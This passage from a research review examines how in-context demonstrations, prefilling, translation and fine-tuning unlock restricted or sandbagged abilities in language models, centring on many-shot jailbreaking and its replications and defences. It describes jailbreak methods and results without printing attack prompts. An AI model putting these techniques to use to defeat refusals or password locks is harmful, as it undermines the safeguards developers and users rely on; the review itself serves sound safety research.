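*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared prompting with fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both the ordinary and the circuit-broken models. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken ones. "Prompting" here covers more than demonstrations. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) later tested two prompting methods separately on Hofstätter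 and colleagues' Mistral models. One put five solved questions in the prompt. The other, called prefilling, wrote the opening words of the model's answer and used no demonstrations. The paper compared the accuracy of both methods on multiple-choice questions with that of fine-tuning all of the weights and of LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead.

| Locked model | Five demonstrations | Prefilling | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
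|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lock, base model | 57.8% | 57.0% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary lock, instruction-tuned | 51.4% | 50.3% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Circuit-broken, base model | 26.8% | 60.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 28.1% | 25.4% | 34.0% | 29.4% |

Against the ordinary lock, five demonstrations worked much better than fine-tuning and about as well as a new weight-level method that Niyigaba and colleagues designed to get past such locks. That method scored 52% on both models. Against circuit breaking, the demonstrations left accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing.

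In the prefilling column, a few opening words with no solved questions opened the ordinary lock just as well as the five demonstrations did. The demonstrations may therefore have worked only because they made the prompt look unlike the ones used to train the lock, not because the model learned from the correct answers. Demonstrations with randomly assigned answers, like those Pan and colleagues used on ordinary models, could separate the two explanations. The experiment also used only five demonstrations throughout, so it can't show whether fifty would have opened the circuit-broken models.

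The fine-tuning results in the table conflict with other work. Le and colleagues locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and, also using multiple-choice questions, recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap by fine-tuning. On their circuit-broken model, fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. Niyigaba and colleagues found almost the reverse: fine-tuning did poorly on ordinary locks and fairly well on one of the circuit-broken models. The amount of data may explain part of this difference. Niyigaba and colleagues set out to recover abilities from a small number of examples, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. The runs by Niyigaba and colleagues also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 17 points for full fine-tuning on the locked base model, and their circuit-broken models differed from the one Le and colleagues used. For these reasons,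 concluding from the table that demonstrations in a prompt generally beat fine-tuning would be unwise.

Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate a recovery, because a model can pick the right letter without being able to write the working program or usable explanation a user wants. Le and colleagues edited the internal activations of one of Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken models and appeared to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only the answer letter. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35% once they required coherent output. The 60.8% for prefilling in the table could be exaggerated in the same way.

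There is good evidence that fine-tuning works against ordinary locks on code, but much less evidence about demonstrations in the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test such demonstrations on their coding models. Le and colleagues edited activations to recover 92% to 105% of the gap on three models specialised for code, but a user with only a chat window can't do this.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tried five demonstrations on models that had no trained lock but were instructed to answer incorrectly. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 27% to 73% for Qwen3 32B, rose by less than four points for Llama 3.3 70B, and fell from 24% to 16% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. These results may be a poor guide to restrictions trained into a model's weights. Le and colleagues located the direction in a model's activations that separates good answers from deliberately bad ones, and found that the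 direction for instructed models was nearly at right angles to the one for password-locked models. An edit fitted to instructed models recovered none of the lost performance in password-locked models.

### Models limited to permitted topics

The topic of the request, rather than a password, unlocks the billing model. Yunis and colleagues tested a topic-limited version of Mistral 7B Instruct against an example supplied by the user. They put one solved request from a forbidden task into the instruction, followed by a new request of the same kind.

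This was one of seven attacks, and the results were fairly consistent across them. Ordinary fine-tuning did poorly, and circuit breaking did better, either alone or after fine-tuning. No method came close to refusing everything it should. Yunis and colleagues suggest that circuit breaking is more robust because it alters the model's representations throughout the prompt, including those of any example the user supplies, rather than only at the end. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by changing the example's position.

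Models restricted to certain topics often answer forbidden requests even when no one is trying to bypass the restriction. In one experiment, Yunis and colleagues allowed six kinds of language task and trained the model to refuse programming and mathematics. After fine-tuning, it refused 95% of programming and mathematics requests but only 28% of other forbidden requests. With a system prompt alone, it refused 42% of those other requests, and with circuit breaking it refused 79%. Fine-tuning worked much better when the training data included many different kinds of forbidden request.

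If the billing company never included requests for poems in the model's refusal training, the model might write a poem even without fifty example poems in the prompt. Getting a poem after showing those examples therefore doesn't prove that they overcame the restriction. A fair test has to make each request with and without the demonstrations, and count only the difference in how often the model complies.

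*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) notes that adversarial text added before or after a request can make a fine-tuned model respond outside its permitted domain, and that one such string can work with many requests, so users can share it. Attackers find these strings by searching for any text that works, and the strings need not resemble worked examples.

### Models that ask for a credential

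*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is meant to let doctors get detailed medical answers from the same model that refuses to give them to the public. The key is a string of ten random tokens in the system prompt. The model is trained on preference pairs (DPO) in which the preferred response to a medical question is a detailed answer if the key is present and a refusal if it is not. The model answers other questions normally with or without the key.

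On the medical task, a version based on Llama 3 8B chose correctly between answering and refusing 99.8% of the time. With the key, its answers scored 92.5 out of 100 for quality, compared with 91.8 for a model fine-tuned on the same medical data with no lock.

In a second, harder task, Liu and colleagues taught models facts about 200 invented authors and locked the facts about 10% of them. The Llama 3 model was right 94.8% of the time, but a model that answered every question, with or without the key, would have scored 90.9%, because most of the test questions called for an answer. No one was attacking the models in this test, but the published precision and recall imply that the Llama 3 model answered about 43 of the 400 protected questions without the key, Llama 2 7B about 69, and Llama 2 13B about 5.

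Liu and colleagues tested whether outsiders could unlock the models with random keys of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, ten of each length. All three models refused every time, which is odd because each sometimes answered protected questions with no key at all. The lack of any test with demonstrations is a real gap. The obvious test is a prompt containing a series of medical questions, each followed by a detailed answer, without the key. In Berczi and colleagues' experiment with a tagged persona, examples mainly affected behaviour under the condition in which they appeared. If that carries over, examples without the key would weaken the lock.

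Random guesses are also a weak test of whether only the exact password opens the lock, because they look nothing like it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) used near misses to test a password lock on harmful behaviour. Altered spellings of the password, and some wrong passwords, raised a score for dangerous answers by 0.14 to 0.55 above the original model's. A filter that standardised spelling and blocked the password did not solve the problem. On one model, the surrounding phrase opened the lock without the password. A model can evidently learn a looser rule than its developer intended, which may make the lock easier for demonstrations to overcome.

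Two later studies replace the secret key with the user's role in an organisation. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports that its models rejected nearly 100% of requests from clearly unauthorised roles, such as outsiders, but that the instruction-tuned ones caught only about 70% of subtler mismatches. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) had models write database queries under rules about who may see which tables and columns. Fine-tuning balanced safety and usefulness better than a second step that checked each query against the rules, though that step also reduced wrongly granted access. These results measure how well a model applies a policy to good-faith requests, but don't show what happens when a user fills the prompt with examples of the policy being ignored.

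### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

Users can bypass a model's lock only if the model still has the locked ability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked inside small transformers to see how fine-tuning had affected an existing ability. They trained a model to count certain letters in a string, such as *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of *b*s was always one more than the number of *a*s, so the model could succeed by counting *a*s as before and adding one.

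That is roughly what the models did when they had seen few counts of *b* in pretraining. If $f$ is the original ability, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is a small adjustment that Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. They supported this in three ways:

- Removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of the original ability after gentle fine-tuning.
- A simple linear classifier, called a probe, could still read the number of *a*s from the model's intermediate activations, even though the model no longer reported it.
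- Further training on the original task restored it in far fewer steps than it took to teach the task to a comparable model that had never learned it.

A test with short children's stories is closer to a usage restriction. Jain and colleagues pretrained models to write stories with particular features, including plot twists, and then fine-tuned them not to write twists. After the most thorough version of this fine-tuning, 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same share as for a model pretrained without twists. But when both models were then trained to write twists, the fine-tuned model learned faster, which shows that it had kept something from its pretraining on them. After 30 steps, 56% of its stories had a twist, compared with 31% for the other model. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%.

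Fine-tuning sometimes damaged the original ability instead of just adding a thin wrapper around it. The damage was greater at higher learning rates, especially when the new task required little of that ability, which fits what Arora and colleagues found after heavy fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues recovered the wrapped abilities by changing the weights, not the prompt. Given their results, demonstrations might recover such abilities too, but an intact ability could still be out of reach of any prompt.

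Le and colleagues studied one such wrapper in password-locked models and found that a few directions in the activations controlled whether the model answered well. When they gradually moved the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from the locked position to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low for about half of the way, then rose steeply and levelled off. If demonstrations push a model along the same path, the first few might have no visible effect and the next few might unlock it. Nobody has shown that demonstrations do this, but the curves for persona prompts show a similar steep rise.

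The direction also depended very little on the subject. Le and colleagues fitted it on school science questions and used it to recover a model's locked answers about hazardous biology. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one subject unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. These locks seem to work like a single switch for answering badly. If so, a user's harmless demonstrations might release a restricted ability that the user could not demonstrate. So far, the evidence for such transfer comes from changes to weights and activations.

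### Fine-tuning and the model's guess about the task

Something must determine when a wrapper acts. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2023) proposes that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt calls for and then applies the matching ability. Fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data, which in the Bayesian law is a change to the prior. The other abilities survive, but the model uses them less often, especially when a prompt resembles the fine-tuning data.

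Researchers tested whether suppressed abilities would return if prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data but kept the same underlying task. In small transformers trained on regression problems, rescaling the numbers restored some of the lost performance. For language models, the researchers translated the prompt into another language, since most fine-tuning data are in English. This partly restored abilities that fine-tuning had suppressed, including the ability to give answers that safety training had taught a model to withhold.

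Translating a prompt makes it less like the prompts that fine-tuning affects most, without adding evidence that the user wants the suppressed task. Demonstrations add that evidence but also change the prompt's form, so the two effects are easy to confuse. The prefilling result on ordinary password locks suggests that a change of form can sometimes be enough to restore the suppressed task.

One of the suppressed abilities was in-context learning. Kotha and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models prompts in which a series of examples implied one response and the wording of the last input invited another. After instruction tuning, the models were more likely to follow the wording and less likely to continue the pattern. So fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to learn from demonstrations, as well as lower its prior on the demonstrated task. A company that trains its billing model heavily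 on direct instructions might get some protection this way, but the model would also learn less from legitimate examples.

### How far the results carry over to real restrictions

Experiments with locked models are more reliable evidence about what fine-tuning leaves in the weights than about how real restrictions respond to prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their models "seem like a poor fit" for testing prompt attacks, because they made no special effort to make the models resist them. Five demonstrations that unlock such a model may therefore fail on a company's model, whose safety training may include thousands of attempted attacks.

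The hidden ability may also be unusually easy to unlock in these experiments. In most of Greenblatt and colleagues' tasks, half of the data used to train the lock included the password, so the model practised giving strong answers while it was being locked. A commercial model gets no such practice with its restricted abilities. When the researchers locked a toy model of 18 million parameters from the start, instead of adding the lock by fine-tuning, unlocking it took two to four times as much data.

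Other ways of training a model to give bad answers can suppress its ability differently. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, to train models to fail whenever a prompt looked like an evaluation. When the models gave multiple-choice answers, one fixed edit to their activations restored nearly all of the ability. When they wrote long answers, the suppression was spread across the text, and in three of four training runs no edit removed it without making the writing worse. Refusals also differ, because the model openly declines instead of giving a bad answer.

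Larger models could be either easier or harder to unlock with demonstrations. The published comparison of five demonstrations with fine-tuning on trained locks used models of about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Larger models usually learn more from demonstrations, so results from small ones may understate the threat. But larger models may learn the lock more thoroughly. In Le and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models, the gap between scores with and without the password grew from 80 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 98 points at 32 billion.

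Topic limits are the most realistic of these restrictions, since a company would train its own billing model in much the same way as Yunis and colleagues trained theirs. The company could also easily repeat their test with fifty poems instead of one, and make the same requests without any poems for comparison.

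## Many demonstrations against refusal training

The experiments on locked and topic-limited models put at most five demonstrations in the prompt. Anil and colleagues used up to 256 against the refusal training of commercial models, and their 2024 study is still the fullest account of what happens as the number of demonstrations grows. They tested models released in 2023, so their success rates can't be used as estimates for models now on sale. The shape of the curve they found, and the way training shifted it, may still hold.

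### Design of the 2024 study

Researchers already knew that a few demonstrations could defeat weak refusal training. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ten harmful demonstrations raised the rate of forbidden answers from 1% to 87% on Vicuna, an open-weight chat model. Commercial models had more thorough safety training and generally withstood prompts that short. Longer context windows raised the question of whether these models would also withstand hundreds of demonstrations.

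To get enough demonstrations, Anil and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled its question-and-answer pairs, set them out as an earlier conversation between a user and the model under test, and added the real request at the end. Most of the experiments ran on Claude 2.0, and they covered three kinds of behaviour:

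- Harmful requests, such as requests for deceptive or regulated content. The helpful-only model wrote about 10,000 of these, based on the usage policies of large AI companies.
- Yes-or-no questions that test for unpleasant personality traits, chiefly psychopathy.
- Insults. Here the 568 questions were ordinary ones that people had asked an assistant, and only the answers in the demonstrations were rude.

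The insults come closest to the billing model's situation, because the restriction concerns how the model behaves and not any dangerous knowledge.

Claude 2.0 itself graded the responses to harmful requests. Using about a dozen labelled examples, it classified each response as a refusal or a potentially harmful answer, and it matched human judgement on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled cases. These grades measure whether the model complied, not whether its answers were correct or would have helped anyone.

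### From five demonstrations to 256

The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five demonstrations, but it worked consistently with 256. On the personality questions and the insults, the model adopted the demonstrated behaviour almost completely. On the harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. The attack still failed some of the time; with 205 demonstrations, requests in the deception category got a harmful answer in 61% of cases.

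Anil and colleagues compared models from different developers only on the personality questions. They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and about 128 demonstrations were enough for all five to adopt the behaviour. They left out Google's models, which did not expose the probabilities the comparison needed. The weakness therefore affected models from more than one company. But the questions required only a yes or no, which is very easy to get from a model, so the result does not show that 128 demonstrations were enough to get detailed forbidden help from GPT-4.

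A separate group within the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviour. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of the requests. The best of the other automated attacks that HarmBench's creators had tried on the same model succeeded on 2%. Some of the attack's failures may reflect the available demonstrations, since the categories with the lowest success rates also supplied the fewest.

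Demonstrations worked even without the model's real role markers. When the researchers labeled the conversation's turns differently, the curve's intercept moved but its slope hardly changed. As demonstrations accumulated, the model's representations of the substitute labels came to resemble those of the real ones. Stripping role markers from users' input may therefore change only the number of demonstrations needed.

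### The power law, with an example

On every task, the NLL of the forbidden answer after $n$ demonstrations followed the power law $C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$, with intercept $C$, exponent $\alpha$ and floor $K$. If $K = 0$, $C = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the NLL is 8 with one demonstration, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.03%. With 64 demonstrations, the NLL falls to $8/\sqrt{64} = 1$, a probability of 37%. The table compares this case with one where $C$ is twice as large and one where $\alpha$ is half as large. Each cell gives the NLL, with the probability of the answer in brackets.

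| Demonstrations | $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $C = 16$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (0.03%) | 16 (0.00001%) | 8 (0.03%) |
| 16 | 2 (14%) | 4 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
| 64 | 1 (37%) | 2 (14%) | 2.8 (6%) |
| 256 | 0.5 (61%) | 1 (37%) | 2 (14%) |
| 4,096 | 0.125 (88%) | 0.25 (78%) | 1 (37%) |

Doubling $C$ raises the number of demonstrations needed to bring the NLL down to 1 from 64 to 256. Halving $\alpha$ instead raises it to 4,096. If the longest prompts in the study held 256 demonstrations in 70,000 tokens, each demonstration took about 270 tokens, so 4,096 would take about 1.1 million, slightly more than fits in a million-token window.

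The two altered models are indistinguishable at 16 demonstrations, although one will fail with one-sixteenth as many demonstrations as the other. A developer can tell which kind of model it has only by testing with long prompts.

A developer could also raise the floor, $K$. With $K = 3$, the probability of the forbidden answer could never exceed 5%, however many demonstrations the user added.

The plain power law is less accurate for very short prompts and has no finite value at zero demonstrations. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues get a better fit by replacing $n$ with $1 + n/n_c$. This curve stays nearly flat until $n$ approaches the constant $n_c$ and then falls steadily, so the first few demonstrations have little effect.

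### Why the curve might take this shape

Anil and colleagues also gave Claude 2.0 demonstrations from six harmless benchmarks, including trivia, logic puzzles and common-sense questions. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the right answer again fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. They infer that many-shot jailbreaking probably relies on the same mechanisms as the rest of in-context learning. If so, developers would find it hard to remove the vulnerability without damaging the model's ability to learn from context.

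They also show how a power law could arise in a much simplified model. Suppose that each demonstration $i$ contributes a vector $v_i$, which partly reflects the shared task and partly the accidents of that example. A single attention head averages the contributions:

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

As $n$ grows, the accidents cancel and $h_n$ settles towards the average contribution $v$. Let $f$ be the probability that the rest of the model turns this signal into a forbidden answer. Small errors in $h_n$ push $f$ up about as often as down, so to a first approximation they have no effect on average. What remains depends on the variance of $h_n$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$:

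$$\mathbb{E}[f(h_n)] \approx f(v) + \frac{c}{n}$$

The constant $c$ depends on how varied the demonstrations are and how sharply $f$ curves. In this account, extra demonstrations give the model a less noisy estimate of the task, whereas in the Bayesian law they multiply the task's odds.

Neither the shared curve nor the derivation establishes whether real models contain such a mechanism. Many unrelated processes follow power laws, and the simplified model always gives an exponent of 1, whereas the measured exponents differed between models. Anil and colleagues left that for others to test.

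### Larger models learned faster, on some tasks

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given NLL. In the worked example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.5 cuts the number from 4,096 to 64. This was the study's most worrying result for the future, because the models that could do the most harm would also be the easiest to jailbreak with a long prompt.

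The paper's own appendix qualifies it. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the researchers fitted results on two ordinary benchmarks, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics), with a formula that includes the model's size $N$:

$$\text{NLL}(n, N) = C_n\left(1 + \frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha_n} + C_N\left(1 + \frac{N}{N_c}\right)^{-\alpha_N}$$

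The exponent $\alpha_n$ is the same for every size here. Larger models have a lower floor, but they do not learn faster from the demonstrations. The formula failed on the psychopathy questions, so the effect of size seems to depend on the task. Neither result predicts how a much larger model would behave after several more years of work on safety training.

### Demonstrations on other topics

A user who wants forbidden information usually doesn't have examples of it, which would be a serious obstacle if demonstrations had to match the request. Anil and colleagues tested whether they do by keeping the final request within the deception category and drawing the demonstrations from other categories. The attack failed when all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with demonstrations of deception.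 Most of the other categories they tried showed the same pattern.

One possible explanation is that a narrow set of examples is evidence of a narrow task. Two hundred discriminatory answers are good evidence that the next answer should also be discriminatory, but little evidence about whether the model should answer other requests it would normally refuse. A varied set fits the simpler hypothesis that the assistant answers everything. Similarly, fifty poems might get the billing model to write another poem but not to help with a school essay, while a mix of poems, recipes and travel tips might get it to do both.

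So with refusal training alone, a user's ignorance of the forbidden subject is weak protection. The demonstrations only have to shift the model towards answering, and the content then comes from the weights. But the test was easy, because any fluent model can write deceptive text and the grading measured only compliance. The experiment therefore does not show that demonstrations on other topics would bring out accurate technical knowledge.

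In the HarmBench tests, demonstrations from the same category as the request raised the success rate slightly, particularly when there were few of them, but Anil and colleagues concluded that matching the category did not determine whether the attack worked.

### What training changed

Anil and colleagues next tested whether more of the usual safety training would solve the problem. They fitted the power law to copies of a model taken at several stages of supervised fine-tuning and of reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model became less likely to give forbidden answers without demonstrations, and the intercept $C$ rose. The exponent $\alpha$ did not fall, and the floor $K$ did not shift significantly. In the table above, this kind of training moves a model from the first column of results to the second.

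Training models specifically to resist the attack did no better. In one experiment, Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to ten demonstrations, using up to a billion tokens. In another, they replaced the usual harmlessness prompts in the reinforcement learning of a smaller Claude 2.0 model with many-shot prompts, so that the model lost reward whenever it followed the harmful pattern. Both methods raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged. When they announced the study in April 2024, the researchers wrote that this "merely delayed the jailbreak".

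After enough supervised training, examples of good behaviour no longer made the same models more likely to behave well, presumably because the models already did so without examples. They still learned from harmful examples as quickly as before.

These results are strong evidence about the training methods of the time, but the claim that the model would fail at any length is an extrapolation well beyond the measurements. The targeted fine-tuning used at most ten demonstrations, and the tests of it used at most thirty. The paper also gives no error bars for the exponents. Claude 2.0 provides some independent support, since it had been through Anthropic's full safety training and still failed at 256 demonstrations. Anil and colleagues left open the possibility that a different kind of training could lower the exponent, and Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the curve on a smaller model.

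Delaying the attack may be enough for some developers, and Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might suffice for a model with a limited context window. They doubt that this protection would last, because combining the demonstrations with another known jailbreak made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length they tried. The combination therefore cancels some of the delay.

### What a change to the prompt achieved

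The largest improvement came from changing the prompt rather than the weights. Anil and colleagues added a short warning before and after the user's text, telling the model that the request might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. For deception requests with 205 demonstrations, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, and the rate stayed low at every prompt length they tested.

They also placed twenty examples of refusals ahead of the user's text, which lowered the rate only from 61% to 54%. By contrast, Chen and colleagues got a large effect on other models from a single refusal placed after the request. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but they suggest that the last item in a prompt has a disproportionately large effect.

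A warning of this kind is not built into the weights, although it works only because the model was trained to heed it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out. Anil and colleagues tested it only on harmful questions, so they did not measure how often it would make the model refuse harmless ones. A billing assistant that treated every long message as a possible trick might annoy many customers.

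Anthropic briefed other AI developers on the attack before publishing and added some defences to its own systems, so even in 2024 a user of a commercial product probably faced different conditions from those in the research.

### Replications on open-weight models

Anthropic kept most of the study's models and data private, which makes work by outsiders valuable. For *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger had a model without safety training answer harmful questions from two English datasets. They machine-translated the resulting 418 pairs into Italian, corrected the translations by hand, and tested six small open-weight models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma families. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 68% with one demonstration to 84% with 32. The NLL also fell for all the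 models, with clearly diminishing returns.

The trend matches the original study's, but the starting point is very different. These models already gave unsafe answers 68% of the time after a single demonstration, which left little restriction for further demonstrations to overcome. Every prompt contained at least one demonstration, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models would have refused without any. Gemma 2B appeared to become safer at 32 demonstrations only because it had started to produce nonsense, which the grader counted as safe.

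In a larger study, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) got different results from Anil and colleagues on two points. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They used 50 requests that the models refused without demonstrations, and counted harmful answers instead of measuring NLL. In most tests, success peaked early, fell as they added more demonstrations, and rose again near the maximum length, instead of rising steadily. Demonstrations on varied topics were also not consistently more effective than demonstrations on a single topic.

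Kim and colleagues suggest that the two studies' findings on topics may differ because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones with a model that had no safety training. The uneven curves are harder to compare with the power law because they appeared mainly when the prompt also contained an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length.

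Kim and colleagues conclude that the length of the prompt mattered more than the number of demonstrations in it. This challenges explanations in which the model treats demonstrations as evidence, because a model might refuse less reliably in a very long context for reasons unrelated to learning a pattern. A rising success rate could reflect either effect. Comparing prompts of equal length with different numbers of demonstrations can separate the two, but few other studies have done so.

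### Published results since 2024

Developers have released several generations of models since the original 2024 study but have published few many-shot results for them. The clearest figure comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On an evaluation taken from the original study, the new model acted on about 25% of requests for harmful advice when the prompt contained a long run of demonstrations, almost exactly the same rate as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3.

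The rate on this test did not improve between early 2024 and the spring of 2025, although Anthropic knew about the attack, had published on it and was working on defences. That lack of change is more informative than the 25% figure itself. In the card, Anthropic describes the weakness as concerning but adds that its protections against the gravest misuse also include safeguards separate from the model's behaviour. The card does not give the number of demonstrations in the prompts, so nobody can place the 25% on a curve of rate against number of demonstrations.

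OpenAI's results from the same period look better, but the requests and grading differed from Anthropic's, so the figures do not show which company's models were more resistant. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that reason at length before answering. Many-shot prompts got harmful answers to fewer than 5% of misuse requests. On a reworded version of the same requests, the rate reached 25%, and letting the models reason for longer did not seem to help. The researchers found that many of the reworded requests were ambiguous, so some of the apparent failures may have been answers that OpenAI's policies allowed.

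Reasoning had a much clearer effect where the rule was unambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues asked the models to solve mathematical problems and told them to ignore a marked part of the prompt, which the attacker filled with demonstrations of wrong answers, such as the correct result plus one. More demonstrations made the models follow the pattern more often, and 64 were enough to mislead them when they reasoned very little. But for any fixed number of demonstrations, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer, even though OpenAI had not trained them to resist this attack.

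In terms of the theory, reasoning may let a model consider whether the demonstrations give it a reason to do anything. The power law describes the probability of an answer that comes directly after the demonstrations, but a model that reasons first produces its reasoning in between. However, the rule in these tests was written in the prompt. A refusal-trained model has to recall its rules from its weights and judge whether they apply, and more reasoning did not improve that judgement on the misuse requests.

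Most tests on newer models use short prompts. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* reports that plain question-and-answer demonstrations never got past GPT-5.4's refusals, while the same content in another form did in 58% of attempts. Adversa AI, a security company, used the paper's attack in a 2026 ranking of AI models and found much lower rates, with one success in 250 attempts on GPT-5.4 at its "high" setting and none in 250 on GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Zero in 250 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. Neither result shows what hundreds of demonstrations would do, and short tests can be misleading, as they were for Claude 2.0.

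Combined benchmarks can't show whether a particular jailbreak still works, because a single score over many techniques can improve while one of them remains effective. In its system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports a score on a filtered version of StrongReject, a collection of jailbreak techniques and harmful requests. OpenAI removed the examples that all its models had handled safely, because the full set had become too easy. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists more than thirty attack methods in its main comparison, but not many-shot jailbreaking.

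No many-shot success rate has been widely reported for Claude Fable 5.2 or the other leading models of late 2026. Results on reasoning models and on short prompts suggest that they may resist long runs of demonstrations far better than Claude 2.0 did, but the 25% that Anthropic reported in May 2025 is a reason not to assume so. A developer could settle the question for its own model by testing it with the surrounding filters switched off and publishing success rates at 0, 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 demonstrations.

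## Training a model to disregard demonstrations

Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, in a single pass through the data, to flatten the curve that Anil and colleagues had only shifted. Panickssery had also worked on that earlier study.

### Training on recoveries

Each adversarial example is a many-shot attack followed by a good answer. The attack contains either 8 to 65 demonstrations of an assistant insulting people who ask harmless questions or 8 to 49 of an assistant answering harmful ones, then one more question of the same kind. The final answer is a polite reply if the question is harmless and a refusal if it is harmful. Training adjusts the model only on this answer, so the model learns to break the pattern without being trained to produce the insults or harmful answers in the demonstrations.

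In half of these examples, the demonstrations carry Llama's real role markers. In the other half, the false conversation sits inside one user message with made-up speaker labels, as if the model's host had removed the real markers. The training set also includes ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles that the model can solve only by learning from examples in the prompt. These are meant to stop the model from learning to ignore examples altogether.

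Ackerman and Panickssery tested the model with 0 to 48 demonstrations on four sets of 100 requests. Two of the sets came from the same sources as the training data, and two were new. For each set, they fitted a straight line to the NLL of the forbidden answer against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. A negative slope means the forbidden answer becomes more likely with more demonstrations. They also had two other language models judge whether the replies to the longest prompts were appropriate. The table gives the results with real role markers, with the two judges' ratings averaged.

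| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Appropriate replies before | Appropriate replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | −0.056 | −0.029 | 55% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, first new source | −0.032 | +0.036 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, second new source | −0.036 | +0.006 | 79% | 96% |
| Insults, same source as training | −0.057 | +0.003 | 4% | 99% |

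On three of the four sets, demonstrations no longer made the forbidden answer more likely. Oddly, the slope only halved on the fourth set, the harmful requests that most resembled the training data. The insult set matters most for the billing model, because the questions in that set are harmless and only the manner of answering breaks the rules. Given 48 rude examples, the original model was rude almost every time, and the trained model almost never was.

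Ackerman and Panickssery also tried the more direct approach of adding vectors to the model's activations to mark which text came from the user and which from the assistant, so that the model would not mistake invented turns for its own. The vectors either had too little effect on the attack or also disrupted ordinary learning from context. In another variant, they also trained the model to predict the false assistant's replies, on the theory that this would sharpen the difference between real and false turns. This flattened the curves very well, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour.

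### What the training cost

A model can resist bad demonstrations by refusing too much, so the researchers tested the trained model on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look harmful. It refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests than it had before training, and at least as many of the harmful ones. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns, its average score fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a difference well within random variation.

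The training did make the model's style worse. In long harmless conversations, both judges preferred the original model's replies, by 53% to about 20% on one set, but they found both models' replies appropriate when they saw them one at a time. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

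To test whether the model could still learn harmless tasks from examples, the researchers showed it strings of sixteen ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of the words "evens" and "odds", and gave no instructions. With anywhere from 1 to 64 examples, the trained model did essentially as well as the original. This is encouraging, but the task is close to the number puzzles in the training set, which were included to protect this ability. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the model could still pick up a company's house style from ten sample letters.

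### Why the earlier study found otherwise

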